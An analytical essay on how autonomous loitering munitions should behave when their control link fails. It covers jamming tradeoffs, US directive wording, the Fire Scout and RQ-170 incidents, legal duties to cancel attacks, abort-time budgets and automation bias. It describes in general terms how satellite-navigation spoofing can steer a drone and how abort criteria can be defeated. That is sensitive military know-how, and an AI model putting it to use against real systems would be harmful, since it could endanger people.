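Continuing to a target that a person has approved can involve a fairly small loss of human control. If an operator approves the radar just before the dive, the munition acts on a judgement at most about 15 seconds old. But if the operator approved it from a photograph taken an hour earlier, a convoy of refugees could have stopped there since. Continuing to search involves a much larger loss of control. The munition would have 110 minutes left, enough to fly 198 km back and forth over the square, and it could dive on any signal that matched its library. People would control it only through what they had set before the link failed.

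### The jamming dilemma

If a weapon is set to stop when it loses contact, an enemy can stop it by jamming its communications. A weapon set to continue avoids this problem, but its operators can no longer abort the attack. The severity of this tradeoff depends on how often an abort would have mattered.

Suppose 100 munitions each dive at a radar that an operator has approved, and jamming cuts the link to 80 of them. An operator with a working link would call off one dive in 20 because something at the target has changed. If the munitions break off when they lose the link, the force completes 19 attacks, all of which an operator would have allowed. If they continue, it completes 95 attacks that an operator would have allowed and four that an operator would have stopped.

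Continuing therefore adds 76 sound attacks and four bad ones, a ratio of 19 to 1. More jamming would increase both numbers but would not change the ratio, which depends only on how often operators would have intervened. In a crowded town, where operators might call off half the dives, continuing would add one bad attack for every sound one. The ratio would probably also be worse for munitions that keep searching, because nobody has approved their targets.

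Another argument for letting the weapon continue its attack after it loses contact is that this discourages jamming, though the effect is probably small in practice. Enemy crews who know that a jammer will not save their radar have less reason to switch it on, so the operator is more likely to keep the ability to abort. But armies also jam to stop other drones and radios, and a crew under attack is likely to try the jammer anyway.

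Engineers can reduce the dilemma by making the link harder to break. Both sides in Ukraine fly small attack drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them, which radio jamming cannot affect. Their operators can abort the attack until the cable breaks or the drone strikes. A cable would not work for the invented munition, which can fly 216 km in two hours and could not drag one around the square.

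Another method is to give each approval an expiry time. An approval that lasts 20 seconds covers the munition's dive, with five seconds to spare, but lapses before the munition could climb away and try again. Over inhabited land, a reasonable setting would let the munition finish a dive under a valid approval if its own abort conditions allow it. In every other case it would hold fire, circle for ten minutes and ditch in the lake. A commander who chooses this setting has to accept that the enemy could still defeat much of the mission by jamming the link while the munition searches.

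### The lost-communications clause in American policy

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried by or integrated with uncrewed platforms. Designers had to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

The clause distinguished between the last two options in the table. It allowed a drone that had lost its link to finish attacking a tank an operator had already selected, but not to look for another. This distinction makes sense because when a person has already chosen the target, jamming removes only the chance to reverse that decision. If the drone goes on to find a new target, no person has chosen it.

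The 2012 clause does not appear in the Department of Defense's updated *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Much of its effect remains, because a semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one intended to attack only what an operator has selected. A drone designed to search for new targets after losing the link therefore has an autonomous mode, and generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The 2012 version also allowed three senior officials to approve weapons that fell outside its rules.

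The protection is weaker in one respect. The old clause specified what the weapon must not do when communications failed, whereas the present definition depends on what the designers intend it to do. A drone that starts searching under jamming because of a software fault could still count as semi-autonomous. Designers have a general duty to minimise failures, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes. But it defines minimising as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the aims of the mission.

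Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, compared the two versions line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He found the definition of semi-autonomous weapons unchanged in substance and did not comment on the missing clause. He thought the most significant clarification was a new definition of "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank.

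That definition can still be hard to apply during an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The drones could refer the question to a person if they had a working link, but otherwise the answer has to be in their software before launch.

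The old clause does not cover the hypothetical munition, because it is an autonomous weapon. The 2023 directive requires such a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its users intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator, and with the link down it can only break off. But losing the link does not by itself put the munition outside that time or area, so officials could approve a version that keeps searching for the full 110 minutes.

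Scharre points to another change that makes communications links more important. The 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if they protected a site or vehicle with people present, who could shut the weapon down by hand. The 2023 version extends the exemption to networked weapons located elsewhere. If the network fails, there may be nobody close enough to shut them down.

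This wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The simplest way to restore the old protection would be to put the clause back and extend it to every weapon with a semi-autonomous mode.

### The Fire Scout over Maryland

A preset response to a lost link can fail, as happened on 2 August 2010 during a US Navy test of the MQ-8B Fire Scout, a 3,150-pound uncrewed helicopter. According to FlightGlobal, controllers at the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off. It should have returned to base but flew north-west instead.

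The helicopter flew about 23 miles (37 km) and entered restricted airspace near Washington. IEEE Spectrum reports that controllers took about half an hour to regain control and that the authorities nearly sent fighters to intercept it. A Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that the helicopter was about 40 miles from the capital.

The Navy blamed a software anomaly, and a Navy commander said the automatic return "did not happen as planned", as quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) says the helicopter was programmed to circle, but the commander's statement is better evidence and indicates that it should have returned. The public explanation does not establish whether the monitor failed to register the lost link or whether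 it triggered the fallback action and that action failed, and engineers would repair those faults differently.

The operator recovered the helicopter by switching to another ground station, according to FlightGlobal. A spare station guards against a fault in the first one but would do little against a jammer that overwhelms the aircraft's own receiver. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights afterwards. It also continued with plans to arm the Fire Scout and awarded the manufacturer a $17 million contract to add a missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy grounds Fire Scout helicopter drones after 2 crashes*.

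If people cannot restore the link to an aircraft, they may have to bring it down by other means. In September 2009, the US Air Force took down an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan after its operators lost control of it, according to Engadget. That worked for one large aircraft in airspace the Air Force controlled, but it would be a poor plan for the invented munition, which could travel 54 km in half an hour of uncontrolled flight, more than five times the width of its square.

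### The RQ-170 and false navigation signals

Returning to base can also be dangerous when the routine runs exactly as written. In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a secret American stealth drone built for reconnaissance. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which switched it to autopilot, and had then sent it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as though it had reached its home base.

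The method he described, known as spoofing, feeds false signals to the aircraft's navigation receiver. The autopilot steers by comparing the position the receiver calculates with the location of home. If false signals shift the calculated position 20 km to the east, the aircraft will end its return 20 km west of home. An enemy can therefore choose roughly where the aircraft lands without being able to give it orders. The enemy jams the link first, both to start the return and to prevent the crew from correcting it.

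American officials attributed the loss to a malfunction. Iran certainly captured the drone, but no public evidence confirms how. Iran had reason to exaggerate its skill, and the United States to deny a weakness. Critics of the Iranian account objected that military receivers use encrypted signals, which are hard to imitate, and that such aircraft carry instruments that estimate position without satellites. Defenders of the account replied that jamming the encrypted signals might make a receiver fall back on the open civilian ones.

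In 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin misled a small civilian helicopter drone with false satellite navigation signals. This showed that spoofing can work against an unencrypted receiver, but it is not evidence about the RQ-170. Whether or not the Iranian claim is true, a return routine should compare satellite navigation with an independent position estimate and have a separate response for when the two disagree. The invented munition needs the same safeguard even if it never returns, because false signals would also shift where it places the boundaries of its square.

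### Drones that finish an attack in Ukraine

Heavy jamming in Ukraine has encouraged the use of terminal autonomy, in which software flies the last part of an attack. An operator marks the target in the video image, and the software tracks it from frame to frame and steers towards it, so jamming near the target comes too late to stop the attack. But if smoke hides the marked vehicle, the software may start tracking a similar one beside it, and the drone will then attack a vehicle that no one selected.

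In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia, an operation it called Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their paths after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact. By this account, a person chose the group, but software could choose among the aircraft in it. That would fit the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon if each group was specific enough.

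The Russian V2U appears to go further. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator where radio control is impossible. If so, it is a fielded weapon that can continue searching for new targets after losing contact. However, the description comes from Russia's opponent in the war, and it does not establish how often Russian forces have let the munition choose targets alone.

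There is little evidence about aborts. Just Security describes what these drones can do without a signal but not whether their operators could still call them off. If the jamming blocks the uplink and there is no other channel, a radio abort cannot reach the drone. The account of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition that Ukraine has also received, is more specific. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection, but operators mostly piloted them and gave up control only at the final dive. Any loss of the ability to abort would be brief if the link held until the dive, and longer if it failed on the approach.

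Anduril's Altius drones have a stricter setting. Just Security says the drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision to attack or abort. If the link fails before that decision, the drone should not attack. This restriction comes from the system's design and operating procedures, so a military that loses too many attacks to jamming might be able to remove it without buying a different drone.

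## Abort criteria and the legal duty to cancel an attack

An operator who can abort an attack sometimes has a legal duty to do so. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) gives the full text. The United States never ratified the protocol, but *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) treats these precautions as customary law that binds all states.

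An abort criterion is narrower than this duty because it specifies a condition that a person or weapon must be able to check. Forces also write abort criteria for other reasons, such as low fuel or danger to their own troops.

### The grounds for cancelling

An object is a military target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. In the ICRC's example, a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to drive soldiers to the front is a military target only while the army uses it that way. A military radar's status is less likely to change, but friendly troops could still capture one while the hypothetical munition is searching for it.

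Places such as hospitals and cultural sites have special protection. A separate rule protects combatants who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight, and a soldier can gain that protection within seconds.

Whether civilian harm is excessive depends on the military value of the target, so an attack can become unlawful either because more civilians are at risk or because the target has become less valuable. Suppose a force sends the munition to open a path for bombers. The ICRC accepts that the force may judge each radar's value in light of the wider attack on the enemy's air defences. If the bombers turn back because of bad weather, destroying the radar achieves much less. Harm to three farmers that a commander might have accepted at noon could be excessive half an hour later. The munition's sensors could not detect this reason to abort, because nothing near the radar has changed.

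The article allows attackers to suspend an attack instead of cancelling it. In a SIPRI report on autonomous weapons and the law, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) note that a new attack presumably needs new legal assessments, but resuming a suspended one may not. They add that the two can be hard to tell apart, for example when a user changes a weapon's target profile during its mission. If the munition climbs away from a bus and dives again four minutes later, a careful force would treat the second dive as a new attack.

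### Apparent to whom?

The article does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent. Its rules on verifying targets address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the rule on cancelling is in the passive voice and names nobody. One answer, in a roundtable paper from IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, is that the duty to take precautions falls on people who have both the authority and the practical ability to take them. The paper rejects some states' declarations that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level.

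Suppose a bus stops beside the radar during the munition's dive. If an operator sees it on the video link and can still abort, the duty clearly applies. If only the pilot of another drone sees it, that pilot cannot stop the munition and can only warn somebody who can. If the munition's camera records the bus but transmits nothing, no person knows about it. It is unsettled whether a fact can be "apparent" to software. If it cannot, a force that leaves the camera unconnected to the autopilot has no duty to cancel, which would give forces a perverse incentive to leave it unconnected.

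Other rules make it harder for a force to avoid the duty by not gathering information. Quéguiner writes that attackers must update their information if time has passed between the decision and the attack. They don't have to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but they must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available. The ICRC adds that they must keep collecting information during the attack as far as feasible. A force with an idle surveillance drone would therefore have to explain why it didn't send the drone to watch, though the rules might require much less of a force without one.

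How long the duty applies depends on when an attack begins, which is disputed. The ICRC says it begins when the weapon is activated, so the duty to cancel covers the two-hour search as well as the dive. It bases this partly on a 1996 treaty on mines, which applies several rules about attacks from the moment somebody lays the mine. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the United States has argued that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. If the attack begins only when the weapon selects a target, the duty covers 15 seconds.

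The difference matters less because Article 57(1) separately requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including those before an attack. Quéguiner argues that this requirement has legal force of its own. A commander who learns that refugees are crossing the square could hardly ignore them just because the munition has not yet selected a radar.

### Abort procedures in air operations

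Forces without autonomous weapons agree on many of their abort procedures before an attack. The procedures are particularly formal in close air support, in which aircraft strike targets near friendly troops. Under published American doctrine, a trained controller tells the aircrew where the target and the friendly troops are, sets any restrictions and clears the attack by radio. The standard order to call off the attack is "abort", spoken three times. The controller should give it if the aircraft is lined up on the wrong target or friendly troops appear to be in danger. The crew can also abort.

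Both the controller and the crew must therefore agree to the attack, but either can stop it. The call is short and includes no reason, so nobody loses time arguing over it.

A crew that has already released a guided weapon may still be able to steer it away. A laser-guided missile flies towards a spot of laser light on its target and follows the spot if the crew moves it. Crews can therefore choose a safe point, such as an empty field, before firing and move the spot there if a civilian appears. The safe point has to be close enough for the missile to reach. Suppose a missile falls almost straight down at 250 metres a second, can veer by at most 20 degrees and has a safe point 300 metres from its target. It must begin to turn at least 825 metres up, a little over three seconds before impact.

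This practice is hard to apply to a weapon that finds its own targets, because nobody can choose a field beside a radar that the weapon has yet to find. People could mark safe points across the whole square, but they would need more than 400 to put every spot within 300 metres of one, and they would have to know that each point was empty. It is simpler for the invented munition to pull out of its dive, which a bomb cannot do.

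People can still make bad decisions under pressure even when they have set criteria in advance. Quéguiner describes "emerging" targets, which appear suddenly and leave time only for a quick analysis based on criteria set earlier. He cites Human Rights Watch's report on the 2003 war in Iraq, which found that American forces usually estimated civilian harm fairly well for planned targets but lacked the time to do so precisely for emerging ones, often resulting in disproportionate bombing. This is one organisation's assessment of one war, but it suggests a problem for search weapons, which have to treat every target they find as an emerging one.

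### Six criteria for the loitering munition

A controller can act on an instruction such as "abort if it looks unsafe". The invented munition needs a condition that it can test with a clock, a navigation receiver, a radar receiver or a camera. Here are six criteria that its users might want, with a case that would defeat each test:

| Abort if | What the munition can measure | A case that defeats the test |
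|---|---|---|
| Less than five minutes of flight remains | Battery charge | A headwind of 10 metres a second stretches the flight to the lake to almost six minutes |
| The munition or the radar is outside the square | Position | False satellite signals shift the calculated position |
| The signal stops or no longer matches the library | Frequency and pulse pattern | A decoy transmits a matching signal |
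| A bus comes within 100 metres of the radar | Size, shape and distance in the camera image | Trees hide the bus |
| The radar's crew surrenders | Posture and movement, at best | The crew waves a white flag while the radar goes on transmitting |
| Civilian harm would be excessive | The number of people in view | The people in view are soldiers, or the civilians are indoors |

The battery, position and signal criteria compare a reading with a number. Engineers can test them thousands of times before anyone uses the munition, and can add a margin for wind or navigation error. It is harder to be sure that a reading still means what it is supposed to mean. A matching signal should come from an enemy radar, but Quéguiner recalls that Yugoslavia used decoys against NATO's bombers in 1999. He also describes how American forces in Iraq located enemy leaders by tracing their satellite phones. Even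 an accurate trace finds only the phone, which the leader may have given to somebody else.

The munition's software can be trained to recognise a large vehicle and estimate its distance from the radar, but it can't distinguish a bus carrying schoolchildren from one carrying soldiers. Users could take the cautious option and set the munition to abort for any bus. A radar crew that learned of this rule could then protect the radar by keeping an empty bus parked beside it.

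A munition can measure whether a site is protected when the site is on a map, as the cemetery was in the test of Arkin's governor. It could not avoid a field hospital that doctors set up on the morning of the attack unless it could recognise the tents and their markings.

Even people disagree about which signs indicate surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France interpret a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as a wish to negotiate. It also compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The movements could look similar to a sensor, although the law protects only the first soldier from attack.

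Designers could try to replace "excessive" with a number, for example by making the munition abort if its camera counts more than five people within 50 metres of the radar. It would then spare a radar surrounded by six soldiers but attack one with two soldiers and three children beside it. A limit of zero would protect the children, but it would also prevent the munition from attacking any radar whose crew was standing outside. A commander could set the limit for each mission to reflect the target's value, but the count would still not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

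More training data may not solve this. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that a learning system needs precisely labelled examples and that the law's terms may be vague by design. The vagueness leaves room for context and lets others challenge a commander's judgement afterwards. Two experienced officers could label the same strike differently, and the software would have to learn from both labels.

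### Whether planning can satisfy the duty

A force could give the munition the battery, position, signal and bus criteria, and accept that it cannot recognise surrender or excessive harm. Lawyers disagree over whether the force may then launch it with nobody watching. The case for allowing this has three premises:

1. The law requires a proper assessment and a lawful result, but it does not require a person to make the assessment during the attack.
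2. Commanders can assess the possible strikes before launch and set mission limits that keep the assessment valid.
3. The duty to cancel requires only what is feasible.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that the law does not forbid autonomous weapons as such and that the lawfulness of an attack depends on how people use them. Jensen similarly finds no requirement for human judgement in Article 57. He thinks machines may in future do the required analysis as well as people or better, and that the standard should be the best possible application of the law rather than the best "humanly possible". Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel in 2019, said that human control can help forces follow the law but should not be an end in itself.

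The ICRC argues that because states and armed groups are abstract entities, only people can carry out their obligations. In its view, machines may perform technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination. According to Jensen, Greece and Germany also hold that the law requires some human control over selecting and attacking targets. Jensen thinks the phrase "those who plan or decide" already covers the commanders who order the weapon into battle, so a person remains responsible even if the machine makes the later assessments.

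This disagreement has little practical effect for now. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac observe that both camps expect the user to foresee whether a weapon could have unlawful effects. The camps differ on whether human involvement is permanent or a remedy for technical limits that engineers may overcome. Jensen's argument concerns what machines may do in future, so a commander whose munition can't assess excessive harm today still has to rely on planning.

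The Netherlands has defended planning as a sufficient form of human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, accept that this may work for targets that people know about and can map in advance. They object to it for weapons that look for targets of opportunity, especially loitering weapons, because the conditions that justified activation may change while the weapon circles. They want human control to act as a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. If people give up all influence after launch, the state still owes civilians a duty of care but can no longer act on it.

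The ICRC also argues from the structure of Article 57 that the instructions attackers issue before an attack cannot be sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers have a continuing duty to cancel. Otherwise, a good enough plan would make that duty pointless.

Defenders of planning can answer that the duty still applies whenever a person learns of a problem and can act. A gun crew cannot recall a shell after firing it, and nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason. The comparison is good for short flights towards a known target, but weaker for the invented munition, because its users have never assessed the particular radar it attacks.

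Planning can still be enough where little is likely to change, as on the ocean floor where the CAPTOR mine lay. If a weapon searched over an inhabited square for two hours, planners would have to foresee the movements of every bus in that time. Mission limits could make this manageable, for example by restricting the search to ten minutes at night over a small area that scouts had just observed.

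### What "feasible" covers

The ICRC's statement of the customary rule requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack, while the treaty text of the duty to cancel does not include the word "feasible". "Feasible" means practicable, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations at the time. The ICRC's online casebook identifies feasibility as the main source of controversy over precautions, and lists the importance and urgency of the target among the factors that may matter.

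Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac note that the meaning of "at the time" is unsettled. If it means the moment of the strike, there is no duty to abort a munition that has no radio link, because nobody can abort it. If it also covers the choice of weapon before launch, the commander has to consider whether a munition with a link is available. The ICRC takes the broader view that a force cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying its autonomous weapon made the precaution impossible, if a different weapon would have made it feasible.

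According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, those who say that the duty extends only to what is feasible also accept that users must consider alternative weapons and tactics if these would reduce civilian harm. There is still dispute over how much military disadvantage a force must accept to keep the ability to abort. Even an unreliable link has some value. In the earlier example of 100 dives with 80 links jammed, operators could still stop one of the five attacks that they would have wanted to stop. A commander might find that worth the extra cost over a town but not over an empty coast. However, a link transmits signals that an enemy can detect, so the force could lose some munitions.

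The ICRC wants designers to let people monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time, but it does not demand constant supervision in every case. Where a weapon does not allow this control, the ICRC says it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with self-deactivation as a backup. But a timer that destroys a munition after two hours would not protect a civilian bus that arrives after one. The exception therefore makes sense only when combined with another limit the ICRC recommends, that autonomous weapons be used only where no civilians are present.

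Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow less autonomy. By default, they want a person to choose each target, possibly from a list that software proposes. If a weapon is defending an occupied site or vehicle, they would accept letting it attack on its own unless a person vetoes the attack. They rule out full autonomy after activation. Under their default, the invented munition could find radars but not decide to attack one. This would prevent many of the mistakes that the six criteria miss. It would also rule out CAPTOR, even though a human veto would have added very little protection for civilians in deep water.

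The British government, like Work, has argued against requiring direct human involvement in every case and wants control to suit the circumstances. That is reasonable, but it also means that supervision can be necessary in some circumstances. A commander who could fit the munition with a working video link and an abort command would need a strong military reason to send it over an inhabited square without them.

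## How much time a person has to abort

A working video link and an abort command help only if the operator has time to use them. The picture has to reach the operator, who has to recognise the problem and decide what to do. The command then has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to change course. An abort works only if:

> picture delay + decision + command delay + manoeuvre < time left before impact

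### The budget for a 15-second dive

Suppose the invented munition's video arrives half a second late and the operator takes five seconds to recognise a problem and decide. The command takes another half-second, and the munition needs three seconds to pull out of its dive. These delays take up nine seconds of a 15-second dive, so the first sign of trouble has to appear within the first six seconds. If it appears later, the munition will hit even if the operator makes no mistakes.

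One criterion for aborting this munition's attack was a bus within 100 metres of the radar. A bus driving towards the radar at 10 metres a second comes within that distance ten seconds before reaching it. If the munition would hit just as the bus arrives, the operator has one second to spare. At 15 metres a second, the bus comes within 100 metres less than seven seconds before impact, which is too late to abort. Widening the radius to 150 metres would restore the one-second margin, but the operator would then abort more attacks because of buses that were about to turn off the road.

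The table shows how the time available to abort changes with the design. The last column gives the chance that the operator can act, assuming trouble is equally likely at any moment in the dive.

| Change | Time needed | Trouble must appear within | Chance of being able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 s | First 6 s of 15 | 40% |
| A satellite relay adds a second each way | 11 s | First 4 s of 15 | 27% |
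| The operator takes 10 s to decide | 14 s | First second of 15 | 7% |
| Software highlights moving vehicles, and the decision takes 3 s | 7 s | First 8 s of 15 | 53% |
| The dive starts at 1,200 m | 9 s | First 11 s of 20 | 55% |
| The command locks the fuze and the munition does not pull out | 6 s | First 9 s of 15 | 60% |

The decision takes the most time and is the least predictable step. Extra information on the screen can slow it down. Puscas warns that displays meant to explain an AI system's reasoning add complexity, which can compromise human control. An explanation that takes two seconds to read would leave the operator four of the six seconds.

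Locking the fuze saves the three seconds that a manoeuvre takes, although the falling airframe can still do harm. A sensible design would offer both commands and choose between them automatically, so that the munition pulls out if it has room and locks its fuze if it does not.

### Close-in naval guns

A close-in gun is a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. The American Phalanx finds and tracks them with its own radar and can fire up to 75 rounds a second without anyone approving the shot.

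Suppose such a gun confirms an incoming missile at 3 km and must open fire by the time it is 1.5 km away. At about 300 metres a second, the missile covers the 1.5 km between those points in five seconds. A sailor at the console has no video delay but needs five seconds to decide and half a second to press the button, so the gun would open fire late against every missile if it waited for the sailor.

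If the ship's main radar detected the missile earlier, at 12 km, the crew would have 35 seconds, enough for one person to judge six missiles in a row. So the missile's speed alone does not rule out human approval. The crew lose the chance to approve shots when they detect the missile late or when many missiles arrive together.

A crew that hesitates during an attack may lose the ship, which is a good reason to let a defensive gun such as the Phalanx fire automatically. But the crew then have almost no chance to correct a mistake, because a two-second burst is over before anyone could recognise the error. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at chaff (metal strips meant to confuse radars) released by the battleship *Missouri*, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

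### How much harm occurs before a halt

An abort stops one attack, but if the weapon is faulty, people also have to stop the attacks that would follow. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. That harm depends on the weapon's explosive power, ammunition, reach and rate of attack, and on the time between the failure and the correction.

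Scharre compares what could happen if different anti-radar weapons had the same faulty seeker. HARM, an American missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little time to find a wrong target. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one target. A reusable drone that attacked without approval could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each shot, they could stop the drone after the first bad one.

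Many copies of a weapon can share a fault, which multiplies the harm. Suppose 40 of the invented munitions are searching when a fault gives each one a 5% chance per minute of attacking something it should not. If it takes five minutes to halt them, each munition has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of having attacked by then, which makes about nine wrong attacks across all 40. If nobody could halt them during a two-hour search, nearly all 40 would attack something they should not.

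Halving the number of munitions, the chance of a wrong attack or the time to halt would reduce the expected total to between four and five, so the best one to reduce is whichever involves the least difficulty or loss. Flying 20 munitions instead of 40 also halves the search. Lowering the chance of a wrong attack means finding a fault that nobody yet knows about. The time to halt is usually the best choice, because much of it depends on procedure.

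With 40 faulty munitions, there is an 87% chance that the first wrong attack happens within a minute. If people notice it, they may spend most of the remaining time working out what went wrong, which can take much longer than five minutes. Scharre recounts that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators in a control room with some 2,000 alarms needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open.

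A force can avoid this delay by agreeing beforehand to pause every munition after any unexplained attack, before investigating. If that cut the time needed to halt the munitions to two minutes, the expected number of wrong attacks would fall from nine to about four. A mistaken pause would lose only a few minutes of searching. The operator also needs a single command that stops the whole group, because stopping 40 munitions one at a time, at five seconds each, would take more than three minutes.

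Launching in stages also limits the harm, even if the first munitions cannot receive a stop command, provided that someone learns about any wrong attacks before launching the rest. If ten are launched first, there is a 92% chance that the fault will appear within five minutes, with only two or three wrong attacks on average in that time.

### Awareness, time and a means to intervene

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) sets three conditions for effective supervision: continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls. An operator who has 30 seconds to press a stop button but no picture of the target has no basis for deciding whether to press it.

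Meeting all three is still no guarantee. The ICRC lists automation bias (excessive trust in a machine) among the known problems, along with the "moral buffer", in which operators shift responsibility for the outcome onto the machine. Intervening can also be dangerous. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing may crash it.

The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always receives an alert and has enough time to act before an attack begins. The invented munition could circle for 20 seconds after it selects a radar, sending pictures, and only then dive. The operator would have 35 seconds in total, and could still abort if a problem appeared in the first 26. Some radars would switch off and escape during the delay, but over inhabited land that loss is worth accepting because the operator would have more than four times as long to notice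 a bus.

### Experiments on people who supervise machines

The five seconds for recognising a problem are enough only if the operator is alert, but people find it hard to watch for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had servicemen watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second, and press a key on the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later half-hours. The test lasted two hours, as long as the munition's search.

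In a study published in 2013, Mary Cummings and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined a task closer to supervising weapons. Thirty people each spent four hours overseeing simulated uncrewed vehicles that needed their input only every 10 to 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, and one of them regularly looked away and then checked back. That habit could work during the munition's search, but an operator who looked away for 20 seconds could miss an entire dive. An alert when the munition selects a target is therefore more useful than an instruction to keep watching.

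Alerts create a different problem when people stop checking anything else. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 in which 80 students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice even though the other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

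For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice that could come from an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, while those with the least knowledge tended to distrust it. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators worse supervisors, though trained crews may behave differently from members of the public answering a survey.

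Taking back control also takes time. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long it took 26 drivers in a simulated self-driving car at 70 miles an hour. When prompted to resume control in a non-urgent situation, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest might have been faster in an emergency, but the range suggests that the time allowed for an abort should not be based on the average, because slower people would not have enough time to act.

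People can also recognise a problem quickly and then respond to it badly. In 2009 ice disabled the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. Scharre notes that they recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost the airspeed readings, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

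### The Patriot and the British Tornado

None of these experiments tested a trained crew under attack. The best public evidence on such crews comes from the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery's computer classifies the objects that its radar tracks and, according to MIT Technology Review, shows the crew its conclusions as icons on a screen.

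The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did.

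The inquiry found several contributory factors. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The battery could have queried the aircraft in an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

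According to Scharre, the system was in a mode that required a person to approve the launch. The crew could therefore stop it, and their minute was more than six times the munition's nine-second budget. But they lacked awareness of the situation. The icon and the lack of an IFF reply both suggested a missile, but neither was good evidence, because the criteria for the icon were too broad and an aircraft with a broken transponder also sends no reply.

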